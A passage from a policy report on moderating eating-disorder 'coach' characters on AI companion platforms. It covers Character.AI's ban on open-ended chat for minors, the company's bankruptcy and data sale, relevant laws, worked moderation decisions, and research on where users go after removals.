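The platform has to delete the coaches first, though. If they remain under innocent names, a helpful results page for "anorexia" does nothing for people who already know those names.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI took a much broader step than any of these. According to Fortune (2025), it announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and then lower that limit. Minors could still make videos, stories and streams with characters.

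According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said that reports and regulators had raised concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If that concern is right, removing bad characters one at a time would never be enough for this age group. The argument is fairly strong for eating disorders, because the tests on two ordinary romance characters showed that a character can give harmful replies even when nothing in its character card is harmful.

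To find minors, the company first predicts users' ages from their behaviour. EMARKETER reported that one of the signals was the type of character a user chose. According to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, the system immediately moves users it judges to be under 18 to the restricted version. Adults moved there by mistake can submit a selfie to an outside company called Persona, and then a government identity document if the selfie is inconclusive.

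An invented example shows how many errors this can produce. SiliconANGLE put minors at about 10 percent of 20 million users. If the prediction caught 90 percent of those 2 million minors, 200,000 would keep chatting. If it also misjudged 5 percent of the 18 million adults, 900,000 adults would lose access until they proved their age, and they would make up a third of everyone restricted. Some would presumably refuse to give a photograph or an identity document to an app where they have shared secrets.

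The error rates aren't public, so nobody outside the company can say how well the ban works. The age checks applied only to accounts in the United States at launch, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Australia's eSafety Commissioner tells parents that under-18s can no longer have open-ended chats, but a rule that relies on a self-declared birth date is easy to evade. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, described that weakness in a guide written while the company was still preparing the ban.

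Even the 10 percent figure may be too low, since a child who claims to be 25 probably counts as an adult. Companies often know more about a user's age than the birth date shows. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a report on Colorado's privacy law, examined Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI and identified five practices that relate to what a platform knows about age, including the age a user declares at sign-up and age data in the app's network traffic.

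Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's ban on minors, while others questioned the age checks and pointed to harms that also affect adults, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Both reactions are reasonable, though the ban does not protect vulnerable adults, such as a 24-year-old with anorexia.

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that the law should not require such measures, because age verification and blanket bans failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Such safeguards fit the evidence on eating disorders well, since better instructions and tests protect users of every age. Parental controls are less promising because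 people with eating disorders often hide their symptoms from their families.

### The bankruptcy and the future of voluntary safeguards

The ban was the company's own decision, and a later owner could drop it. This began to matter when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026).

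Two days after the filing, the 40 attorneys general warned the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General). In late November, the coalition, which had grown to 42, challenged the terms of the sale. It argued that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" that state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

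The data for sale included chats about eating disorders and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The proposed terms wouldn't have bound the buyer to the existing privacy policy or to users' requests to delete their data. The company may well have made the scores to protect users, but they were still included in the planned auction. They are close to the list of vulnerable people that a careful monitoring system would avoid creating.

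The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Harrison Dupré reported that a judge approved its role on condition that it reveal its backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million for the app, brand and models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that about $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney will pay $20 million for some other assets, including a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court still has to approve both deals. Its hearing, originally scheduled for 3 and 4 December in the *Chapter 11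 Update and Transaction Notice*, is now set for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, which gives the states part of what they asked for. But the company can exclude only the accounts it recognises as minors', so the account of a 15-year-old who claimed to be an adult would still be transferred. The company also says the buyer is committed to its safety standards. The states have good reason to want that commitment made a condition of the court's order, which would be much stronger than a statement in a press release.

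### What the law requires

Laws can keep a safeguard in place when a company gets a new owner. No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to pass one. The table summarises the parts of the main legal texts elsewhere that cover self-harm, eating disorders and minors.

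| Place and text | Self-harm and eating-disorder content | Minors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California: Senate Bill 243 (Business and Professions Code, from section 22601) | The operator must keep and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services | If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content |
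| New York: General Business Law, article 47 | The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services | No separate duty; every user gets regular reminders that the companion isn't human |
| United Kingdom: Online Safety Act 2023, sections 12 and 61 | Covers content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an eating disorder, self-injury or suicide | Services that children are likely to use must prevent them from encountering this content |
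| European Union: Digital Services Act, article 28; AI Act, article 5 | Neither article names eating disorders | Platforms open to minors must protect their privacy, safety and security; AI systems may not exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm |

These are the duties as lawmakers first passed them. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026, so a platform's lawyers should check for later additions.

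Only the British law names eating disorders. In California and New York, a company could argue that a character that praises a user for skipping meals hasn't produced "self-harm" content, and a court might have to decide. A cautious platform would include eating disorders in its protocol anyway.

California's extra duties apply only to users the operator *knows* are minors, which gives a company a reason not to check users' ages too closely. Colorado's privacy law is better because its duties also cover platforms that wilfully disregard a user's age.

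The British Act requires platforms to use highly effective age checks to keep children away from eating-disorder content, unless their terms ban that content for everyone. Platforms that ban it still have a broader duty to keep children from encountering it. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users make and share with others. A character that only its creator can use fits that description less clearly. Making a starvation coach private might therefore reduce a company's legal risk while leaving the creator in danger.

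### Three characters and three decisions

A moderator has to consider how bad the behaviour is, how strong the evidence is and how many people could meet the character. The three invented characters below differ on all of these.

| Character | Severity | Certainty | Audience | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vesna, a coach whose card tells her to punish the user for eating | High | High: two reviewers agree | 60 users, through a private link | Delete now and check the creator's other characters |
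| Julian, a possessive boyfriend whose card never mentions food | High | Moderate: he encouraged not eating in 12 of 59 test chats, against 3 of 59 for a plain character | 5,000 chats a day | Suspend new chats, change his instructions and retest |
| Linnet, a recovery companion who says her old doctor was useless | High if she discourages treatment, otherwise low | Low: the reviewers disagree | 900 users | Leave her up, keep her out of recommendations and test her within days |

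The reviewer should delete Vesna even though she has the smallest audience, because the harm is plain from her card and her 60 users probably include people who went looking for it. The reviewer should save the card first, so that software can recognise a near-copy. If the creator has published three more coaches, the company should suspend the account. If Vesna is the creator's only violation, a warning that explains the rule makes more sense, and it can include a link to help, since the creator may be ill.

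Julian's case is more urgent because of his audience. If he encouraged users not to eat as often in ordinary chats as he did in the test chats, it would happen in about 1,000 chats a day. The true number is surely lower, because the test users were chosen to be at risk and most real users talk to him about other things. Even at a tenth of that rate, a week's delay would mean about 700 harmful chats. Suspending him is easy to reverse, so the company can do it on evidence that wouldn't justify deletion. The company should tell the creator that the problem is in the character's replies and that nobody is accusing them of writing the harmful content.

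If Julian still fails after the change, the company should delete him. It should also address the plain character's three failures, because they suggest that the underlying model occasionally encourages anyone who asks.

The important test for Linnet is a conversation with a simulated user in recovery who is thinking of leaving her therapist. If Linnet tells the user to stay or to find a better doctor, the company can recommend her again. If she says that doctors are all the same and that the user needs only Linnet, she breaks the rule, and the company should freeze her while the creator rewrites the card. An age limit would be wrong in either case, because it would keep a 17-year-old from a safe Linnet who might help, and would still let a 40-year-old talk to an unsafe one who could do harm.

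### Appeals and records

A creator should be able to appeal against any of these actions, including less visible ones such as removal from recommendations. A different reviewer should decide the appeal, and should answer the four labelling questions before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

European law sets minimum standards. Under article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a company must give the affected user its reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether software made the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain and doesn't allow the company to decide complaints using software alone. Very small companies are exempt from article 20, and these probably include some of the role-play sites with the worst characters.

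The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how many mistakes a company makes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 characters, 100 creators appeal and 40 win. Those wins are 40 percent of appeals and 4 percent of removals, but either figure would mislead as an error rate. The company then has a second reviewer read a random sample of 180 of the 900 removals that nobody appealed, and nine turn out to be wrong. That is 5 percent, which suggests about 45 mistakes among the 900. Adding the 40 successful appeals brings the total to about 85 mistakes, or 8.5 percent of all removals, and more than half of them were never appealed.

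For each decision, the reviewer should save:

- the whole card as it stood that day, and the version of the model that played it
- what led to the review, such as a user report, a classifier or a failed test
- the answers to the four labelling questions, with the words that support each one
- the action, the reason given to the creator, and the result of any appeal

The model version matters because Julian's failures may disappear or return when the company changes models. With the saved card, a later reviewer can judge what the first reviewer saw, even if the creator has since edited the card.

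The record should describe the character and leave out its users. A reviewer can write that 12 test chats failed without naming anyone. Reviewers also shouldn't note that a creator seems to have an eating disorder, even if it looks obvious. The note wouldn't change whether the card breaks the rule, and another company could acquire it if the platform went bankrupt.

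## Measuring where users go after a removal

A platform can easily count the characters it deletes, but the count doesn't show whether anyone is better off. After it removes a character that coaches people to starve themselves, that character's users can stop having such conversations, or continue them on the same platform with another character or different wording. They can also move to another platform, or to somewhere private, such as a model on their own computer, where no moderator will see them.

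Most of these outcomes look alike in the platform's logs, because someone who is getting better, someone who has joined a rival site and someone who now runs a character at home all stop appearing there. Even someone who stays may seem to have quit if the detector doesn't recognise their new words. Michigan Public (2025) reported that after TikTok banned the SkinnyTok hashtag, many people were still spreading unhealthy weight-loss advice on TikTok and elsewhere. Anyone counting only posts under the hashtag would have concluded that the ban had worked completely.

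### French eating-disorder websites, 2010 to 2012

Critics of removal worry that it drives people with eating disorders into closed groups. *Online networks of eating-disorder websites* (Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro, 2013) supported this view with two maps of French websites about anorexia and bulimia, made in March 2010 and March 2012 by software that followed links from site to site. The first map had 559 sites and the second had 593. Only 296 were on both, so 263 had gone and 297 were new. The network had not shrunk despite years of pressure from lawmakers and web hosts.

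The network's shape had changed, though. Both maps showed clusters of heavily interlinked sites around a few hubs that collected material and passed it on. In 2010, sites in the middle of the map connected the clusters, but by 2012 the middle was almost empty. Surviving sites had more links than the rest and often connected their neighbours within a cluster, but fewer of them connected one cluster to another.

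In *Banning pro-ana websites?*, an earlier blog post on the same maps, Casilli calls this the "toothpaste tube effect". Pressure on the middle of the network squeezes sites towards the big clusters at either end. Isolated sites join those clusters too, and members increasingly see only one another's material. Site owners also keep two or three copies of their work in case a host deletes one, so removals can increase the number of sites. Casilli and colleagues conclude that doctors and charities will find these communities harder to reach, because health campaigns lose the sites in the middle that could have spread their message.

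The researchers observed the number of sites, the turnover and the links. They inferred from these that censorship caused the change, but the evidence for that is weak. They had no comparison group, such as French blogs about an illness that nobody was trying to censor, and half of all personal blogs may disappear within two years anyway. They also didn't report how many of the 263 missing sites were closed by a host and how many had owners who lost interest or recovered. The paper opens with the bans on Tumblr and Pinterest, but those companies announced them only weeks before the second map, too late to explain it.

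Two other explanations fit the maps. The software worked less well on social networks than on blogs and forums, so if the bloggers with the most varied contacts had moved to Facebook, the links between clusters would have vanished from the map even though the contacts continued. Also, three backup copies of one blog, linked to each other, would look like a tight group of three bloggers.

The maps also can't show how many people went private. The surviving sites often had openly pro-eating-disorder names, but a crawler finds open sites most easily. According to Casilli's post, some sites used passwords or hid from search engines, and the software probably missed many of those. The study is good evidence that an eating-disorder network can keep its size through years of removals, but it doesn't show whether the removals made the network more closed.

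### Why comparing platforms doesn't settle it

Lerman and colleagues compared Twitter, TikTok and Reddit, and their results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Twitter had the weakest moderation and the most openly pro-anorexia groups. The researchers conclude that effective moderation significantly reduces harmful social dynamics, but they didn't compare any platform before and after a change in its rules. Their Reddit data begin in January 2019, just after Reddit closed its pro-eating-disorder forums, so those forums could not be in the sample. The data also cover different lengths of time, about six months for Twitter and more than six years for TikTok.

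The finding that Twitter's groups were more isolated also comes from comparing different kinds of network. The researchers connected Twitter users who reposted each other, but connected Reddit forums when a post in one mentioned another. An anorexia forum could be well connected by that measure even if its members never talked to anyone outside it. The researchers had no data on who interacted with whom on TikTok.

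Displacement would distort the comparison. Suppose two platforms each have 100 people in pro-eating-disorder groups. One closes its groups, after which 40 members stop participating and 60 join groups on the other platform. A researcher who arrives later finds nobody in such groups on the strict platform and 160 people on the lax one, so moderation would seem to have made a difference of 160 people, although only 40 stopped. If all 100 had moved, the gap would grow to 200 even though nobody had stopped.

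### What happened after Reddit banned whole communities

Researchers have better data on Reddit's bans of hateful forums because they could follow the same accounts before and after. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied two forums that Reddit closed in 2015. One was r/fatpeoplehate, where members ridiculed pictures of fat people, and the other was racist. The researchers took everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum and paired each person with a user of related forums that stayed open, matching them on account age, number of posts and the score other users had given their comments.

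After the ban, 21.2 percent of the r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10.5 percent of the matched users. The ban therefore seems to have driven about 11 percent of them off the site, or at least off those accounts. Among those who stayed, use of hateful words from a hand-checked list fell by about 91 percent relative to the matched users. For the racist forum's members, it fell by 81 percent. Some moved their activity to other Reddit forums, but hate speech there didn't measurably increase. Members also set up replacement forums, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

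Some r/fatpeoplehate users regrouped on Voat, a site similar to Reddit with looser rules. The researchers found 1,536 of the subreddit's usernames there and wrote that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem". That count misses anyone who picked a new name.

The large fall in hateful words is partly automatic, because the analysis included posts in the banned forums, where nobody could post slurs after they closed. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) avoids this problem in its study of Reddit's ban of about 2,000 forums in June 2020. It counts only comments that users of the banned forums made elsewhere on Reddit, and finds about 20 percent fewer slurs. These users were no more likely than others to leave the site, and the most active of them commented slightly more than before. Users of the banned forums replied to one another more often for about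 a week and then went back to normal, so the groups don't seem to have re-formed on Reddit. However, a list of slurs can't detect hatred in coded language, so part of the 20 percent fall may be due to users switching to other words.

Neither study followed people who left. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) did this for r/The_Donald, a forum of Donald Trump's supporters, and r/Incels, a misogynistic forum. Both communities set up their own websites when Reddit acted against them. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move and fitted one trend line to each period. The table shows the gap between the two lines on the day of the move.

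| Measure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers per day | down 36% | down 96% |
| Active users per day | down 63% | down 81% |
| Posts per day | down 54% | down 55% |
| Posts per active user | up 31% | up about 123% |

The paper reports some drops of more than 100 percent for r/Incels because it divides each drop by the forum's average over the previous four months, when the forum was growing quickly. The first three rows of the table instead divide by the level that the earlier trend had reached on the day of the move.

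Posts per user rose on the new sites mainly because casual members had stayed behind, so the rise isn't evidence that the move made people more committed. The researchers found 8,651 users from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels with the same name on both the old and new sites. These users had been far more active than average before the move, and afterwards they typically posted less, by about 43 percent and 31 percent respectively.

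The r/The_Donald users became more hostile. Among matched users who had written toxic posts both before and after, the toxic share of posts rose by about a third. The r/Incels users showed no clear change. Across the whole r/The_Donald community, the toxic share rose by 42 percent in posts that mentioned favourite targets such as Democrats. If the same increase applied to all posts, a 54 percent drop in posts would still mean about 35 percent fewer toxic posts.

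The falls may overstate how many people stopped, because the study followed each community to only one new site. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues mention that another Reddit forum, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular after the r/Incels ban. A later dataset has 50,379 users for r/Braincels over its lifetime, compared with 2,270 on the new r/Incels website in its first 120 days. Many of the 50,379 were probably new, but many r/Incels members may never have left Reddit.

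### Hate groups and people who are ill

Some of these findings should apply to eating disorders. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that Reddit made the forums easy to discover and that the new websites lost this advantage. A starvation coach persona in a public catalogue also gains users because it is easy to discover, so deleting it should reduce the number of newcomers even if every existing user finds a replacement.

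But a hateful forum needs a crowd, and Reddit's replacement forums disappeared before they could gather one. The main protection in the Reddit studies was that a small copy of a community is a poor substitute for the original. That protection is mostly missing for characters, because a coach works just as well with a single user.

Success also has to be measured differently for eating disorders. When somebody stops posting slurs, other people read fewer of them, even if the person's beliefs haven't changed. But somebody who stops talking about not eating may be just as ill, and may have lost company that helped them, as some of the people Feuston's team interviewed did. A study would therefore have to measure symptoms as well as what people say.

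One encouraging result is that a recovery forum was busier than expected after Reddit banned two misogynistic communities. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, studied r/exredpill, a forum for people leaving such communities, and used 48 other forums to estimate how active it would have been without the bans. Activity was 88 percent higher than estimated after the r/Braincels ban and 65 percent higher after the other. The researchers found little evidence of an increase when Reddit only hid communities from search and put a warning in front of them.

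The dataset has about 12,700 users in the recovery forum and 173,000 in the two banned ones, so even a large percentage rise could involve only a small share of the banned users. Posting in a recovery forum is also only a first step. Still, the result suggests that a platform should tell the users of a deleted coach where to find support. Nobody seems to have checked whether eating-disorder recovery forums grew after Reddit's 2018 bans, which would be worth doing.

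A sudden influx can also cause trouble for a support group. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) reports that so many r/fatpeoplehate users arrived at a similar forum that its moderators temporarily closed it to outsiders. The paper also reports extra activity in a supportive weight-loss forum, but some of it may have come from that forum's own members discussing the ban of a forum that had abused them. An increase in posts on a related forum therefore doesn't prove that the banned users have moved there.

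### Movement between persona platforms

Nobody seems to have counted how many people change persona platforms after rules get stricter, although there is plenty of talk about it. When Kieserman and colleagues analysed Reddit posts about Character.AI, one category covered moving to other platforms and the tools users had built to help. Graphika found a group of Reddit posts recommending platforms with fewer restrictions. One member of the self-harm community on X shared a chat from a smaller site and called it "darker than character ai".

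*Technically Love* (2026) found complaints about filters and policies in nine of the companion forums it examined. One person who used Character.AI to vent objected that the filter now blocked even comfort. In another post, a user asked for a good alternative. These complaints suggest that clumsy filters drive away people who weren't looking for anything harmful.

People threaten to leave a platform more often than they actually leave, so talk of leaving is weak evidence that they moved. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), a study of discussions on Voat, therefore separates explicit talk of moving from general complaints about Reddit's policies, and treats neither as proof that identifiable users moved.

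A few people describe leaving a particular app. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), a user who had once spent over ten hours a day on Character.AI said the site lost its spark after it restricted violent content. Others drifted away when they began to see more people. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quit a platform that asked for a face scan, for fear of being hacked or identified. The posts don't always say whether these people started using another app, and they aren't about eating disorders.

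Larger changes could offer better evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, reports that a Chinese rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companion apps in 2026, and that users mourned the loss. Researchers could ask former users what they did next. But losing every major app at once would probably push more people towards private models than losing one character would.

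Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors might also have helped show where users go, but its age checks were easy to evade. Anyone who compares traffic before and after October 2026 will have trouble separating the effects of safety rules from those of the company's bankruptcy.

### Why characters are easy to copy

A deleted character is easier to rebuild than a closed Reddit forum, whose members lose the archive, the moderators and one another. A user needs only the character's card, which some sites let people download as a file. A file saved before the deletion still works afterwards, and one person can pass it to hundreds of others.

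The copy can then run on another platform or on a private computer. Graphika found people in every community it studied who had the skill to run models themselves, and others who relied on their advice. Its examples of downloadable cards for private use involve sexualised characters, but a card for a starvation coach would use the same format.

A coach is harder to copy when its creator has hidden the definition. This gives limited protection, though, because most cards seem to have no definition, and a user can imitate a coach from its name, greeting and manner of speaking.

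A copy running on a private model without safety training might be worse than the original, and no classifier or helpline link would interrupt it. Deleting a character is still worthwhile because most people won't have saved the card, but a moderator should assume that the most committed users can get it back.

### When displacement cancels the benefit

A simple formula shows when a removal does more harm than good to a character's existing users:

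remaining harm = r + d × k

Harm before the removal is set to 1. The share of users who continue on the same platform is *r*, and the share who move elsewhere is *d*. The term *k* is how many harmful replies the people who move get, relative to before, so *k* is 2 if they get twice as many. The remaining users stop and add no harm.

Suppose 20 percent of users continue in place (*r*), 30 percent move (*d*) and 50 percent stop. If *k* is 2, the remaining harm is 0.2 + (0.3 × 2), or 0.8, a fall of 20 percent. If *k* is 3, the remaining harm is 1.1, a rise of 10 percent even though half the users stopped. The break-even value of *k* is (1 − *r*) ÷ *d*, which is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. The table keeps *r* at 0.2 and varies *d*.

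| Share who move | Remaining harm if k = 2 | Remaining harm if k = 3 | Break-even k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Nobody has measured *k* for starvation coaches, but other results allow a rough guess. In the 16-platform benchmark by Wei and colleagues, the worst platform gave unsafe replies about twice as often as the best. A user who moved from the best to the worst and chatted as much as before would have a *k* of about 2. If they chatted 43 percent less, matching the fall in posting among r/The_Donald's matched users, *k* would be just over 1. If they chatted 50 percent more, it would be about 3. Political posting is a poor guide to how much an ill person talks to a coach, so none of these values is reliable.

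Private models may need their own term. Suppose 20 percent of users continue in place, 25 percent move to another platform with a *k* of 1.5, and 5 percent move to a private model with a *k* of 6. The remaining harm is then 0.2 + 0.375 + 0.3 = 0.875, and the 5 percent on private models account for about a third of it.

The formula also leaves out people who would have found the character later. Suppose a coach has 100 users and would have gained 50 more over the next few months, but after the removal only 10 of those 50 find something similar. Even in the bad case above, where harm to existing users rises to 1.1 units each, the total is 110 + 10, or 120 units, compared with 150 if the coach had stayed. The removal still reduces total harm by a fifth, but a platform that looked only at the total would miss the added harm to existing users, who are probably the most ill.

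### Estimating each term

| Term | Data that would estimate it | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r, continuing in place | Flagged chats by the character's former users, before and after | Too low if they adopt words the detector misses |
| d, moving | A follow-up survey, or volunteers who share which apps they use | Too low if people who moved don't reply |
| k, relative exposure | Chats that volunteers donate from both places, or the same simulated users on both platforms, combined with time spent | Too high if movers are compared with average users |
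| Share who stop | The same volunteers, with questions about symptoms | Too high if silence on one platform counts as stopping |

A weakening detector can hide the whole problem. Suppose flagged chats among a coach's former users fall from 1,000 a week to 200, which suggests that *r* is 0.2. But the users have changed their vocabulary, and the detector's recall on their chats has dropped from 80 to 40 percent. The true numbers are 1,250 before and 500 after, so *r* is 0.4. With *d* at 0.3 and *k* at 2, the remaining harm is then 1.0, and the apparent 20 percent improvement has vanished. (The example ignores false alarms.)

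The people who move may also have been the heaviest users already. In that case *r* and *d* should be shares of earlier exposure, because shares of people give too much weight to casual users. For example, if 30 of 100 users get 20 harmful replies a week each and the other 70 get 10 each, the total is 1,300. If the 30 heavy users then move and get 24 each, 20 of the others continue as before, and 50 stop, the new total is 720 + 200 = 920, a fall of 29 percent. Using shares of people, with a *k* of 1.2, would have given a fall of 44 percent.

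Outside researchers usually track where users go by matching usernames. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a collection of data from before and after moderation decisions, does this for Reddit communities that re-formed on Voat. The method works less well for users of AI personas because their conversations are private. An outsider who finds the same name on two platforms learns nothing about what the person discusses there. Matching names would also link people's accounts through an illness they may have hidden from their families. Volunteers are a better source, although people who want to protect a harmful habit are less likely to volunteer.

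Use of private models is the hardest to measure because no company sees the chats. Download counts for a card give some idea of interest, but some people never use the file and others get it from friends. Surveys are probably the only practical way to estimate how many people use private models. They should continue for more than a few weeks, since people can move more than once. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory moved from Reddit to Voat and later to another site, according to *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*.

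### A staggered rollout

A platform can learn what effect its removals have by making them in a random order. Suppose it extends its rule to characters that romanticise eating disorders, like Odile, the dancer in the labelling guide, and has 2,000 existing characters to remove. If checking them all takes about two months anyway, some have to wait, and the platform can choose which at random. It should immediately delete any coaches that tell users to starve, because no experiment justifies leaving them up.

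Characters with the same creator or many of the same users should be grouped into clusters, because otherwise a person could be in both the removal group and the waiting group. The company could then randomly assign the clusters to four removal waves, two weeks apart, and follow the people who had used each character before the rollout began.

Suppose 10 percent of the first wave's users had a flagged chat in the week before the removal and 6 percent did a month later. If the share among users of characters still awaiting removal fell from 10 to 9 percent over the same month, the removal accounts for 3 points of the 4-point fall. Both groups experienced the same school holidays, model changes and news about the company, so those can't explain the 3-point difference.

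The company can also survey both groups about other apps. If 20 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the waiting group have started using another companion app, the removal probably caused 12 points of the first group's movement, and the other 8 would have happened anyway. The survey should be optional, and the company should delete the link between answers and accounts once it has the totals.

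Di Lizia and Shevchenko matched the banned forums with similar ones that stayed open and repeated the analysis on those, because people chosen for being active in January tend to be less active by June whether or not anyone bans anything. A persona platform could do the same with harmless characters of similar size. If their users also appear to change on the removal date, something is wrong with the method. Di Lizia and Shevchenko also cite a study of Facebook's staged removal of the leaders of hateful organisations, which found that their audiences then saw and produced less hateful content.

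With four waves two weeks apart, this design has no comparison group left after six weeks. For a longer comparison, the company could delete every character on schedule and randomly vary what users see next. Some would get a plain notice, and others a notice with links to an eating-disorder service and a reviewed recovery companion. Both groups lose the harmful character, so the company can follow them for a year without leaving anyone exposed to it. This wouldn't measure the effect of the removal itself, but it would show whether offering help makes people more likely to stop rather than move elsewhere.
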